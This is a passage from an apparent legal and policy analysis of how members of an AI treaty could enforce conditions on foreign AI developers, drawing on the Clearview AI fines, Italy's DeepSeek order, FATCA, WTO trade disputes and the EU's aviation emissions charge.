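Members could instead let people harmed by a model sue its developer for compensation, and an American court might enforce the judgment like any other debt. The American court would first check whether the member's court had jurisdiction over the developer by American constitutional standards. A developer with thousands of paying customers in the member state would find jurisdiction hard to dispute, while one that had only posted a file online would have a better defence.

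A regulator may still be able to collect an unpaid fine if the firm has offices in its territory. By September 2026 Ireland's data regulator had imposed fines of about €4.5 billion but received barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine before the company owes it (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). Ireland can wait because Google, Meta and TikTok all have large offices in Dublin. TikTok also has offices in London, and in September 2026 it dropped an appeal and agreed to pay Britain £12.7 million over its handling of children's data (The News International, *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026).

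### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photos of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police and security agencies. A client uploads a picture, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where the photos appeared. According to the privacy group noyb, Clearview says it has collected more than 60 billion photos. It didn't ask the people in them for permission, and five European regulators have fined it.

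| Country | Decision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU penalties total €95.7 million. Clearview had not paid any of them by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by two newsrooms. Greece could not deliver its decision. The regulator sent it through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, which recorded in September 2024 that no company representative had come to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment," and said the regulator had wanted to name and shame the company.

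After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer said the company had no office or customers in the EU and did nothing else there that would bring it under the GDPR (Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024)). This is a weak legal argument, because the GDPR also covers companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU without selling anything there. But it has worked in practice, because Clearview had no European sales to lose and its main customers are American agencies such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

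Only in Britain did the company contest its fine. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator, the Information Commissioner, had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling on 6 October 2025. Its official summary, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), gives three main conclusions:

- A company can monitor behaviour by automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no human watches anyone.
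- The law also covers a company whose work is related to monitoring by its clients.
- Clearview does not escape the law by working for foreign police and security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine itself was justified. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The three questions before the court were whether Clearview monitors people in Britain, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign governments exempts it (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The company denies monitoring anyone and says an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No judgment had been reported by early December.

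If the regulator wins, British law will reach further, but the regulator may still have trouble collecting £7.5 million from a company in New York. Members of an AI treaty could easily have the same problem. Judges could uphold their authority over a foreign developer, and the developer could go on ignoring that authority.

Regulators have since tried other methods. The Italian regulator asked the US Federal Trade Commission to help it notify Clearview officially, and one of the Italian commissioners hoped an American judge might then order the company to cooperate (Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*). That looks optimistic, given how American courts treat foreign penalties. The Dutch regulator has investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable.

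In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Because criminal law can reach people as well as companies, the managers could face prison if prosecutors won, particularly if they travelled to Europe. This might worry the head of an AI company that recruits and raises money around the world, but it would matter much less to someone willing to stay in their own country.

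Clearview takes courts more seriously when they can reach its assets. In June 2024 it agreed to settle privacy claims in Illinois, in a deal that lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million. A federal appeals court later threw out the settlement, partly because it offered "meager" benefits to some of the people affected (Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

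### Who is within reach

A developer with no assets in a member state may still need companies there to deliver its product or collect its money. Members can give those companies their own duties and fine any company that breaches them.

| Within reach | What members could require | How use might continue |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | Receive orders and hand over records | The developer never appoints one |
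| Business customers | Stop using the model | Employees use it privately |
| Importers | Show proof of approval at the border | Someone describes the goods falsely |
| App stores | Remove the app | People use the website or an installed copy |
| Cloud hosts | Stop running the model | The developer rents computers elsewhere |
| Payment firms | Refuse payments to the developer | Free access, cryptocurrency or a foreign reseller |
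| Internet providers | Block the developer's addresses | A VPN, which sends traffic through another country |

A local representative is the weakest of these, because the developer has to appoint one. Clearview never did, and the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* records that the Dutch regulator treated this as a further breach of the GDPR, but the company could ignore that decision too. Even an appointed representative may have little to lose. Under European guidance summarised by Mondaq, regulators can start enforcement through a GDPR representative but can hold it directly liable only for its own limited duties. Members could strengthen the requirement by forbidding app stores and payment firms from dealing with any developer that had not appointed a representative.

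Business customers are much easier to control than people using a chatbot at home, who have less to fear. The Dutch regulator banned the use of Clearview and warned that organisations using it could face "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). A hospital has auditors and a reputation to protect, so it probably would not risk a large fine to use a slightly better model.

Internet providers can block a service for those private users, but this can also cut off unrelated services, which often share internet addresses. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system briefly blocked Google Drive by mistake. Payment firms can be more precise because they know which company receives the money. But they can do nothing about a free service, and Solomon found face-search services that operated anonymously and charged in cryptocurrency.

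### How the United States made foreign banks report

The United States has used intermediaries to pressure banks around the world. Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010 to find Americans who hid money abroad. It wanted foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts. Congress could not send inspectors into a bank in Zurich, so it made American companies withhold 30 percent of certain payments to any foreign bank that did not take part.

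Suppose an American company owes a Swiss bank $1 million in interest. If the bank has not joined the scheme, the company must send $300,000 to the US tax authority and only $700,000 to the bank. If the company pays the bank in full, it can owe the $300,000 itself. The United States therefore does not have to collect anything in Switzerland.

Privacy and bank-secrecy laws at home barred many banks from agreeing to report. Their governments had to change the rules or let their banks lose money. More than 100 jurisdictions reached agreements with the United States. Most of these agreements let banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the information on. Under a second type, the government allows its banks to report directly to the United States.

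FATCA therefore put pressure on governments through their companies, even though it did not certify countries. Certifying individual AI firms might do the same where a developer wanted to comply but its home country's law prevented it. It would put little pressure on a government whose law already allowed the developer to comply, since that government would have nothing to change.

The results on tax evasion are less impressive than the number of agreements. In 2018 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the tax authority had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and was still not ready to enforce it. Many of the reports lacked valid taxpayer numbers, so officials could not match accounts to people. Some foreign banks also avoided the work by closing Americans' accounts.

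Members of an AI treaty could order their payment firms to withhold 30 percent of what customers paid an unapproved developer. Take the invented developer with $10 billion in revenue, a 40 percent profit margin and a total compliance cost of $500 million a year. If it could not raise its prices, its yearly profit from member markets would be:

| Share of revenue from member markets | If it complies | If it refuses and loses 30% of payments |
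|---|---|---|
| 5% | Loss of $300 million | $50 million |
| 15% | $100 million | $150 million |
| 30% | $700 million | $300 million |

The developer would comply to avoid a ban that would cost it 15 percent of its revenue, but it would rather pay the 30 percent withholding than comply. The withholding would tax unsafe models but leave them on sale. FATCA avoids this problem because banks usually earn far less than 30 percent on the payments that pass through them, so few could afford to stay outside. Members could raise the rate, but if a model is too dangerous to sell, they would do better to order payment firms to refuse the money altogether.

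### What Italy's order against DeepSeek cut off

Italy tried several of these methods on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January Italy's data-protection regulator asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

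The regulator called this answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. Italians had been using DeepSeek's service, which made its argument weaker than Clearview's.

The order stopped only some people from using the service. New users could no longer get the app from the Italian app stores, but at first the website still worked and people who had already installed the app could keep using it. A VPN could get around a block on the app or the website. When OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks in 2023, after an order from the same regulator, demand for VPNs in Italy jumped.

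Other authorities had more success by giving DeepSeek a way to return to the market or by going to the app stores. South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded it to suspend new downloads in February 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, changed its privacy policy and resumed downloads in April. In June Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which obliged them under EU law to consider removing it. At the start of 2026 DeepSeek, which had earlier acted as though Italian law did not apply to it, gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users about false answers.

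Members could probably stop most use of our developer's hosted model by hospitals, banks and government offices, and make private use less convenient. They would find it harder to stop a local software company from using the model through a reseller abroad and selling the answers under its own name.

### Published weights

The Italian order did not affect the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company had published ten days earlier under a licence that let anyone use and change them. By the end of January Microsoft was offering R1 from its own data centres, so an Italian business could use the model without sending anything to China. That was a good result for a privacy regulator, but a safety regulator that had banned R1 as dangerous would have failed to stop Italian businesses from using it.

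Members could order Microsoft to stop offering DeepSeek's R1, because Microsoft has offices and customers in their markets. They could also order model-sharing websites to take down the model's files, and fine businesses that ran it. These orders would matter most for the largest models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most users of the full version need a commercial host. But DeepSeek also published smaller models trained on R1's answers, and some of these run on a laptop, so their users don't need a host.

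A banned model can also return under another name. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released its own version of R1, retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity said where its model came from, but someone trying to avoid a ban would hide this. Members would also need to ban models derived from the original, and investigators would have to show that a renamed file came from it.

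Few governments are ready for this work. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply-chain security and open-source AI. Even a well-prepared government could act only against the hosts and users it could identify.

### Goods designed with a banned model

Customs officers can stop the surgical robot at the border. Trager and colleagues also suggest banning goods even when an uncertified model was used only to design them. But such goods may contain no trace of the model, much as electronics cleaned with CFCs contained no CFCs. Members could check them in three ways.

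**Declarations** are the cheapest option. Each manufacturer would sign a statement that it had used no banned AI, and members could prosecute the importer for knowingly submitting a false one. Large companies would probably take this seriously. But a carmaker may buy its software from a supplier that hires freelancers, and if it doesn't know whether they used banned AI, it can't honestly sign the statement.

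**Supply-chain audits** trace the work back through those suppliers. Auditors could look for payments to the developer and records of requests to its servers. They would miss an engineer who used a personal account or ran the open-weight model on a private computer. Suppliers outside the treaty would also have to consent to being audited, and the cost would fall heavily on small companies.

**Random checks** examine a few manufacturers closely. Suppose using the banned model saves a manufacturer $2 million a year, inspectors check one manufacturer in 20 each year, and a check detects illegal use half the time. A cheating manufacturer would have a 2.5 percent chance of being caught each year, so the penalty would have to exceed $80 million to make cheating unprofitable. Losing access to member markets might cost a carmaker that much, but a small supplier would go bankrupt well before paying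 that amount.

The United States applies a stricter rule to goods from Xinjiang, in western China. Since 2022 it has presumed that they were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Laboratories can help enforce this rule because cotton carries chemical traces of where it grew. Code carries no reliable trace of which models engineers consulted while writing it, so if treaty members copied the presumption, manufacturers would have to prove that their engineers had never consulted a particular model.

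The most practical arrangement is probably to require declarations for all goods, check some of them at random, and reserve audits for products such as brakes and medical devices, where a hidden mistake could kill someone. Testing the brakes themselves would often protect drivers better than finding out which model helped design them. The wider ban's main purpose would be to reduce the developer's sales.

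### Losing revenue without removing the risk

Leakage weakens the threat of exclusion, because the developer keeps the sales that continue through VPNs and foreign resellers. In the invented example, a developer with 15 percent of its revenue in member markets makes a profit of $600 million a year there and would pay $500 million to comply. If more than a sixth of that profit survived a ban, refusing would be more profitable than complying.

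A ban may reduce the danger from a model by much less than it reduces the firm's revenue. Suppose a ban stops 90 percent of the use of a model that can help people make biological weapons. The hospitals and schools that obey were unlikely to misuse it, while someone planning an attack has a strong reason to find a VPN or download a copy, and could also work from a country outside the treaty. The ban would still help if the model's main danger were careless mistakes in hospitals, because the hospitals would stop using it.

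Exclusion also doesn't prevent accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Once a developer has lost its customers in member markets, it has less reason to give evaluators access or report the next incident. Members might get more safety by offering excluded developers a way to return, as South Korea did with DeepSeek, than by making a ban permanent.

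## Do trade law and the law of jurisdiction allow such conditions?

Even if the treaty's members are able to shut out a foreign developer, international law may not allow it. The law of jurisdiction limits how far a state's rules may reach. Trade law is the more serious obstacle for members. It limits what a state may do at its own border, because almost every government, including those of the United States and China, has promised not to exclude foreign products without good reason.

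### When a sale at home makes conduct abroad relevant

The legal scholar Joanne Scott distinguishes extraterritorial laws from the "territorial extension" of law. An extraterritorial law applies to foreign conduct that has no relevant connection to the state's territory. Under territorial extension, something local, such as a sale, triggers the law, which then takes account of what happened abroad.

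If a member state punished anyone in the world who trained a large model without a licence, its law would be extraterritorial. It would be using territorial extension if it instead let its hospitals buy a hosted model only when the developer had trained it under a licence. Both laws might require the same things of the developer, but the second would affect the developer only once it wanted a customer in that state. The AI Act's copyright duty works in the second way, and in 2011 the EU's highest court accepted similar reasoning for a charge on airlines' emissions.

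Ryngaert (2015), in *Whither Territoriality*, questions how much the trigger limits a state. Ryngaert argues that territory used to protect states from interference by other states, and that the EU now uses it to spread its own rules. One of the milder examples is the EU's timber regulation, which bans wood harvested illegally abroad but defines "illegally" by the law of the country where the trees grew. Members of an AI treaty could likewise require only that a developer had obeyed its own country's AI laws. Few governments would object, but the condition would achieve nothing if the country had no such laws or repealed them.

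A condition is easier to justify when it concerns the product on sale. Rules on how a developer trains and tests a hosted model do so, because training and testing affect the answers that a hospital in a member state receives. A rule that covered every model the developer trained, including those it never sold, would have a much weaker link to the sale. Members would have to defend it mainly on the effects basis for jurisdiction, by pointing to the harm an escaped or stolen model could do on their territory.

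Territorial triggers also overlap. If the developer sells in forty countries, each can set conditions on the same training run, and one may forbid what another requires. Ryngaert lists several ways out, including mutual recognition of equivalent rules and common international standards. A treaty provides common standards among its members, but it doesn't settle conflicts between those members and the developer's home government. Ryngaert still defends the EU's practice, arguing that a weak territorial link at least lets somebody act when governments can't agree on a global problem, and that the EU often accepts foreign rules that protect people equally well.

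### Is a condition on an essential market coercion?

A developer's government could object that companies aren't really free to stay out of a large market. Ryngaert makes this point about airlines, which can hardly afford not to fly to Europe. If a company can't afford to leave a market, a condition of sale affects it much as a direct order would.

*Revisiting Coercion* (2023) summarises the rule in international law that one state may not use coercion to intervene in matters that another is free to decide, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Whether to regulate AI seems to be such a matter for a country that has joined no AI treaty.

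Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, tested how far this rule covers economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent and finally banned all trade. The ICJ (1986) declined to treat any of this as unlawful intervention, though it gave almost no reasons. It added that a state may stop trading with another whenever it chooses, unless a treaty or other legal duty requires it to continue.

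The best reply to the objection that such conditions are coercive is that states have no general right of access to one another's markets. A treaty member that sets conditions on access is therefore usually withholding something it was never obliged to grant. If a complete embargo was not unlawful intervention, a ban on unsafe AI models is unlikely to be.

But the court did find that the embargo violated the treaty of friendship and commerce that the United States had signed with Nicaragua in 1956. Members of an AI treaty have made far more extensive trade promises to most of the world.

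Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, warns against simply excluding economic measures from the meaning of coercion. Milanovic proposes asking instead whether the target was free to decide the matter, and argues that pressure to make a state keep an existing legal obligation generally can't be prohibited intervention. Treaty members couldn't use that defence against a non-party, because it has no obligation under their treaty. On this approach, a condition that applies to companies is safer than a ban on a whole country until its parliament passes a law, because the ban directly targets a decision that belongs to the country's government.

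### Is AI a good or a service?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the main trade agreements. Members of an AI treaty could agree to set these agreements aside among themselves, but they couldn't take away the rights of a WTO member outside the treaty. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so our developer would have to persuade its own government to bring one.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. The surgical robot is a good. The hosted model looks like a service, because the customer pays for answers and keeps no product. The open-weight model is harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded file is a good, a service or something else.

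Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a legal appendix that it is debatable whether trade law applies to AI, since no WTO agreement mentions AI, but they assume that it does. This is reasonable, because in 2009 WTO judges held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music sold over the internet, although China had argued that it meant physical products such as CDs.

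GATT generally forbids import bans on any good, but GATS forbids limits such as quotas only in the service industries that a country has promised to open. A country that never promised to open computer services could therefore keep foreign AI services out, but it would normally still have to treat all foreign countries equally.

### Equal treatment and international standards

WTO members may not favour one foreign country's products over similar products from another. They also may not favour their own companies in goods, or in services they have opened to foreign firms. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that AI regulations that give local developers an advantage could break international trade rules, even if governments didn't intend to discriminate.

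Country certification is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. If two surgical robots are identical and members admit only the one from a certified country, the members are discriminating by origin. GATS, which covers trade in services, is more flexible. It lets a country recognise another country's licences as long as it gives other countries a fair chance to show that theirs are equally good.

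A separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade governs mandatory product standards. It lets governments set standards for purposes such as safety and national security, provided they don't restrict trade more than necessary. Governments should normally base their standards on international ones where these exist. If a government's standard follows an international one and serves a legitimate purpose, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though the complaining country can try to prove otherwise.

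Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed IAIO could write these standards. That would help members, but the WTO does not recognize every group's standards as international. In a 2012 dispute over labels for dolphin-safe tuna, WTO judges rejected a standard from a body that countries could join only by invitation. For its standards to qualify, the IAIO would have to be open to every WTO member on equal terms, including countries whose AI it was excluding.

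The agreement on technical barriers also covers only goods, so its presumption probably wouldn't apply to the hosted model. It deals with the characteristics of products and how companies make them, so a rule that excludes a robot because its home country has a weak AI regulator may not count as a technical standard.

### The exceptions

A measure that breaks the basic rules can still be lawful under an exception. GATT and GATS both allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, or public morals. The public morals exception has covered concerns about conduct abroad. Ryngaert mentions the EU's ban on seal products. A WTO panel thought moral concern about the hunt could in principle justify the ban, although the EU had not applied it even-handedly. A rule against models that could help someone make a biological weapon would more naturally rest on protecting life and health.

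To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider four things:

- how important the interest is that the measure protects;
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it;
- how much the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

An alternative to the measure counts only if it would protect people just as well. The complaining country has to propose one, and the defending country can then explain why it would not work.

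A measure that passes this test must also satisfy the opening clause that both agreements attach to their exceptions. Under that clause, governments may not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use an exception to disguise protection of their own industry.

GATT, GATS and the WTO's agreement on intellectual property also have a security exception, which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The word "considers" gives governments more freedom than the United States had in the Nicaragua case. The 1956 treaty in that case exempted only measures that were "necessary", so the ICJ could judge for itself whether the 1985 US embargo was necessary. It noted that Nicaragua's policies, and American criticism of them, had been the same for four years, and found no evidence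 that they had become a threat in 1985.

But the WTO exception has limits that Trager and colleagues don't discuss. Outside nuclear materials and military supplies, it covers action in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. A general fear of what AI might do in ten years would probably not qualify, but a foreign model's attack on a member's power grid might if it caused a serious crisis between the two governments.

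The exception also covers duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. Countries could rely on it if the UN Security Council ordered them to exclude dangerous AI, but the United States and China can each veto such an order.

### How the United States lost the shrimp case and then won

The most useful precedent for an AI regulator concerns sea turtles, which drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers. Where its own trawlers were likely to meet turtles, the United States required them to use turtle excluder devices, which are grids with an opening that lets turtles escape from the net. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles. A country could avoid the ban by getting a certificate from the United States, which usually meant requiring the devices on its own boats. From May 1996 the ban applied worldwide.

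India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The first panel ruled that a country could never use the exceptions to make market access depend on other countries' policies. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, the judges who heard appeals, rejected that reasoning. They wrote that such conditions may be "a common aspect" of measures under the exceptions, and that the panel's interpretation would make most of the exceptions useless. Their ruling is the legal basis for thinking that conditions on market access can ever be lawful.

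The judges also accepted the American law's purpose. GATT has an exception for conserving "exhaustible natural resources", and they held that it covers living species as well as minerals. But the United States lost because of how it had applied the law.

First, it required other countries to adopt "essentially the same" programme as its own. Officials checked whether a country required excluder devices and in practice ignored any other steps it took to protect turtles, even if its waters and fishing methods were different.

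The United States also accepted or refused shrimp based on the country they came from instead of how the boat had caught them. A trawler that used the same device as an American boat still could not sell its shrimp in the United States if its government had no certificate. The judges found this hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting turtles, and it suggested that the United States cared more about changing other governments' laws.

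The United States had also negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort to negotiate with the countries that complained. The judges thought this especially unfair because turtles migrate through many countries' waters, so protecting them requires cooperation.

In July 1999 the United States revised its guidelines but left the law unchanged. It would now certify any country whose programme was "comparable in effectiveness", even if that programme did not use excluder devices. If officials provisionally refused a country, they would explain why, suggest improvements and consider new evidence. They would also admit shrimp that boats from uncertified countries had caught with the devices. Meanwhile, the United States joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

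Malaysia challenged the new rules and lost in October 2001. It argued that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before restricting trade. The WTO Appellate Body replied that this would give every country in the talks a veto. Malaysia warned that a powerful country could offer to negotiate over its own standard, wait for the talks to fail and then impose the standard anyway. In response, the judges required serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate, and comparable efforts with each group of countries. They upheld the panel's finding that the ban was justified only as long as such efforts continued.

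The ruling leaves some doubt about how much the exemption for individual shipments mattered, because the judges relied mainly on the flexible standard for countries and on the negotiations. An American court had also ruled that admitting shrimp from uncertified countries broke Section 609, though it had not ordered the government to stop. It is therefore unclear whether a flexible system of country certification would survive a legal challenge without an exemption for careful companies in uncertified countries. Given what the judges said in 1998, members of an AI treaty would take a considerable risk by leaving one out.

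### Online gambling and the hosted model

The hosted model resembles the online gambling services in a case that Antigua and Barbuda brought against the United States. Companies in Antigua took bets from Americans over the internet, which US federal laws prohibited. In 2005 the Appellate Body found that the United States had opened gambling services to foreign competition in its GATS commitments, apparently without meaning to, and that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero.

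The judges nevertheless accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, since remote gambling raised concerns about organised crime, money laundering and addiction among young people. They also held that the United States didn't have to consult Antigua first, because talks with an uncertain outcome were not an alternative that could protect Americans equally well.

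The United States lost on the opening clause because it couldn't show that it applied the ban equally to domestic and foreign companies. Another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

A member state could make the same mistake by banning a foreign model for failing a safety test while exempting a local developer it wanted to help. Even an exemption for models already used in local hospitals could create a legal problem if most of those models were domestic. WTO judges would expect a member that was serious about a risk to apply the rule to its own companies too.

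### Testing two designs

Suppose members consider two designs. Under the first, they ban all AI from uncertified countries. Under the second, any developer can sell if its model and its safety practices pass the members' tests. The likely results are:

| | Ban on AI from uncertified countries | Condition that any firm can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Probably lawful, but open to the coercion objection | Lawful where a sale triggers it and the condition concerns the product |
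| Equal treatment | Breaks the rule for goods, and probably for services | Complies if local and foreign firms face the same tests |
| Technical barriers (goods only) | May not count as a product standard | Helped by an international standard from an open body |
| Necessity | Weak where members could test the product instead | Strong if the tests reduce a serious risk |
| Opening clause | Likely to fail, because it shuts out safe firms | Likely to pass if members apply it evenly |

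Members could best defend the ban by arguing that tests of a finished model miss some dangers, such as theft or accidents involving unreleased models, and that only a competent national agency can watch for these every day. That argument would fail against a developer that gave independent inspectors full access, unless members could show that a government's legal powers made a real difference.

Members could make the ban much safer legally by accepting any comparably effective national system and letting firms in uncertified countries qualify separately. They would also have to offer serious negotiations to every affected government. The result would resemble the American shrimp rules of 1999. This legally safer version would be fairer to companies but, like any form of firm certification, would put less pressure on uncertified governments to join the treaty.

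A ban on all goods designed with uncertified AI would be the hardest version to defend, because regulators could test the goods instead. Testing a car's brakes, for example, restricts trade far less than banning the car.

### Would the IAIO's trade controls pass?

Trager and colleagues conclude that the IAIO's trade controls would probably satisfy the necessity test, as long as the controls reduced risks from AI. They are probably right that WTO judges would treat protection from serious AI risks as a very important interest. They also acknowledge that two parts of the test, the controls' contribution to safety and the alternatives to them, would depend on how the controls were designed.

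Their conclusion is too optimistic for the plan they describe. The plan would certify countries and "not firms or AI projects", so a careful company in an uncertified country would be in the same position as the trawler that used an excluder device. Their appendix mentions the ban on unjustifiable discrimination but doesn't test the plan against it or discuss the shrimp case.

An AI ban would also be harder to defend than the shrimp ban was. The exception for natural resources covers measures "relating to" conservation, so the United States didn't have to prove that its ban was necessary. The exception for life and health is stricter, and members would need evidence that the ban itself reduced the danger. That evidence could be hard to get if people kept using the model through VPNs or downloaded copies.

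In other respects, the IAIO would be in a stronger position than the United States was, because many countries would have negotiated its standards together and any country could apply for a certificate. If members added a route for individual firms, Trager and colleagues' conclusion would be much more convincing.

### Promises not to demand source code

Some trade agreements limit what members can ask a developer to reveal. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from requiring access to source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from the other two. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code. Japan and the United States agreed to a similar ban in 2019. A Canadian or Japanese regulator that demanded an American developer's training code before every sale could therefore breach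 a trade agreement even if WTO law allowed the demand.

The clauses allow regulators to obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against leaks. An inquiry into why a particular model had escaped would easily fit this exception. A routine demand for the code of every new model is more doubtful, because it might not count as "specific".

It is also unclear whether the clauses protect a model's weights. Weights are numbers produced by training rather than instructions someone wrote, so they don't look like source code in the ordinary sense, but a developer could argue that they contain the algorithm. Members could avoid most of this problem by testing how a model behaves, which doesn't require its code, or by letting developers voluntarily show their code to an approved evaluator.

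The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, contains similar clauses, but they cover only mass-market software and exclude software for critical infrastructure. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting a ban on source-code demands in WTO talks on digital trade, partly to leave governments room to regulate large technology companies.

### Rulings that nobody can enforce

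A WTO case over AI might never reach a final ruling. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Panels still decide cases, but a government that loses can stall the case by appealing, because WTO members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending.

This makes it easier for treaty members to impose a doubtful ban, since they could lose before a panel and keep the ban in place. But they also couldn't get a final ruling in their favour if the other side appealed, so a precedent as useful as the 2001 shrimp decision would be much harder to win today.

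Whether a WTO dispute can reach a binding decision depends partly on where the developer is based. The EU, China, Japan, Canada and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. If the EU banned Chinese models, China could pursue the case to a binding decision. The United States has not joined this arrangement, so if the EU banned American models, whichever side lost before the panel could block the ruling.

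## What can the firm's home government do in return?

A government that dislikes the conditions other countries set on its companies can respond without waiting for a WTO ruling. It can forbid its companies to comply, put tariffs on the treaty members' exports, or cut off trade in something the members need. The EU faced several such responses in 2012, when it tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions.

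### The charge on foreign airlines

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and factories to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments limit the number of allowances, and companies can buy and sell them. In 2008 the EU decided to include aviation from January 2012. Every airline, European or foreign, would need allowances for the whole of any flight that took off from or landed at a European airport. Airlines would get most of their allowances free and buy the rest. An airline that handed in too few would owe €100 for each tonne not covered, and the EU could eventually ban it.

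American airlines sued. They calculated that on a flight from San Francisco to London, 29 percent of the emissions occurred over the United States, 37 percent over Canada, 25 percent over the high seas and only 9 percent over the EU. A London court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which upheld the charge on 21 December 2011. The judges reasoned that an aircraft at a European airport is on EU territory, where the EU has full authority over it. The EU could therefore make compliance a condition of flying there, even though much of the pollution happened elsewhere.

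Other governments did not accept the ruling. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to join the scheme without official permission. More than 20 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures. In March the parent company of Airbus said China was holding up orders for 45 jets worth about $12 billion. Airbus and several European airlines then appealed to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain to end the dispute.

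But most foreign airlines had begun to comply. By May nearly all had reported their 2011 emissions to European authorities, and only ten Chinese and Indian airlines had refused.

On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed a one-year suspension of the charge on flights between Europe and the rest of the world. It said it wanted to give the International Civil Aviation Organization time to agree on a global scheme. The next day the US House of Representatives gave final approval to a bill that let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply. President Obama signed it two weeks later, but by then the secretary had no need to use it. The EU later extended the suspension several times but kept charging airlines for flights within Europe.

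The global scheme that governments agreed on in 2016 is much weaker. Airlines only have to offset their international emissions above a baseline, by paying for projects that cut emissions elsewhere, and countries did not have to take part before 2027. Still, governments had discussed the problem for almost 15 years without agreeing on any such scheme, so the European charge probably sped up the agreement.

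The EU had a favourable court ruling and could easily enforce the charge by grounding any airline that refused to pay. The Commission's official reason for the suspension was progress in the global talks, but the threat to European exporters very probably mattered too. Airbus stood to lose billions in sales, while the whole world would have shared the benefit of lower emissions. Members of an AI treaty could likewise find that their own exporters want them to drop a lawful condition.

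### Laws that forbid compliance

A blocking law forbids companies to obey a foreign rule. The American airline law was mild because it left the decision to a minister. The EU adopted a stricter one in 1996, after Congress passed laws to penalise foreign companies for doing certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists, and lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

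The statute was useful in bargaining. For more than 20 years, American presidents suspended the part of the Cuba law that let Americans sue foreign companies. But the statute has been much less effective at controlling what European companies do. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the statute's list. The French oil company Total left a gas project in Iran anyway. It had explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing.

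The German subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, a group that earned about half its turnover in the United States, also cancelled an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts. The bank sued, and in 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that German judges had to weigh the aims of the blocking law against the harm to the company.

Both companies had more to fear from the US government than from the EU. An American AI developer would usually have more to fear from its own government than from the treaty's members, so an American blocking law would probably work better than the European one has.

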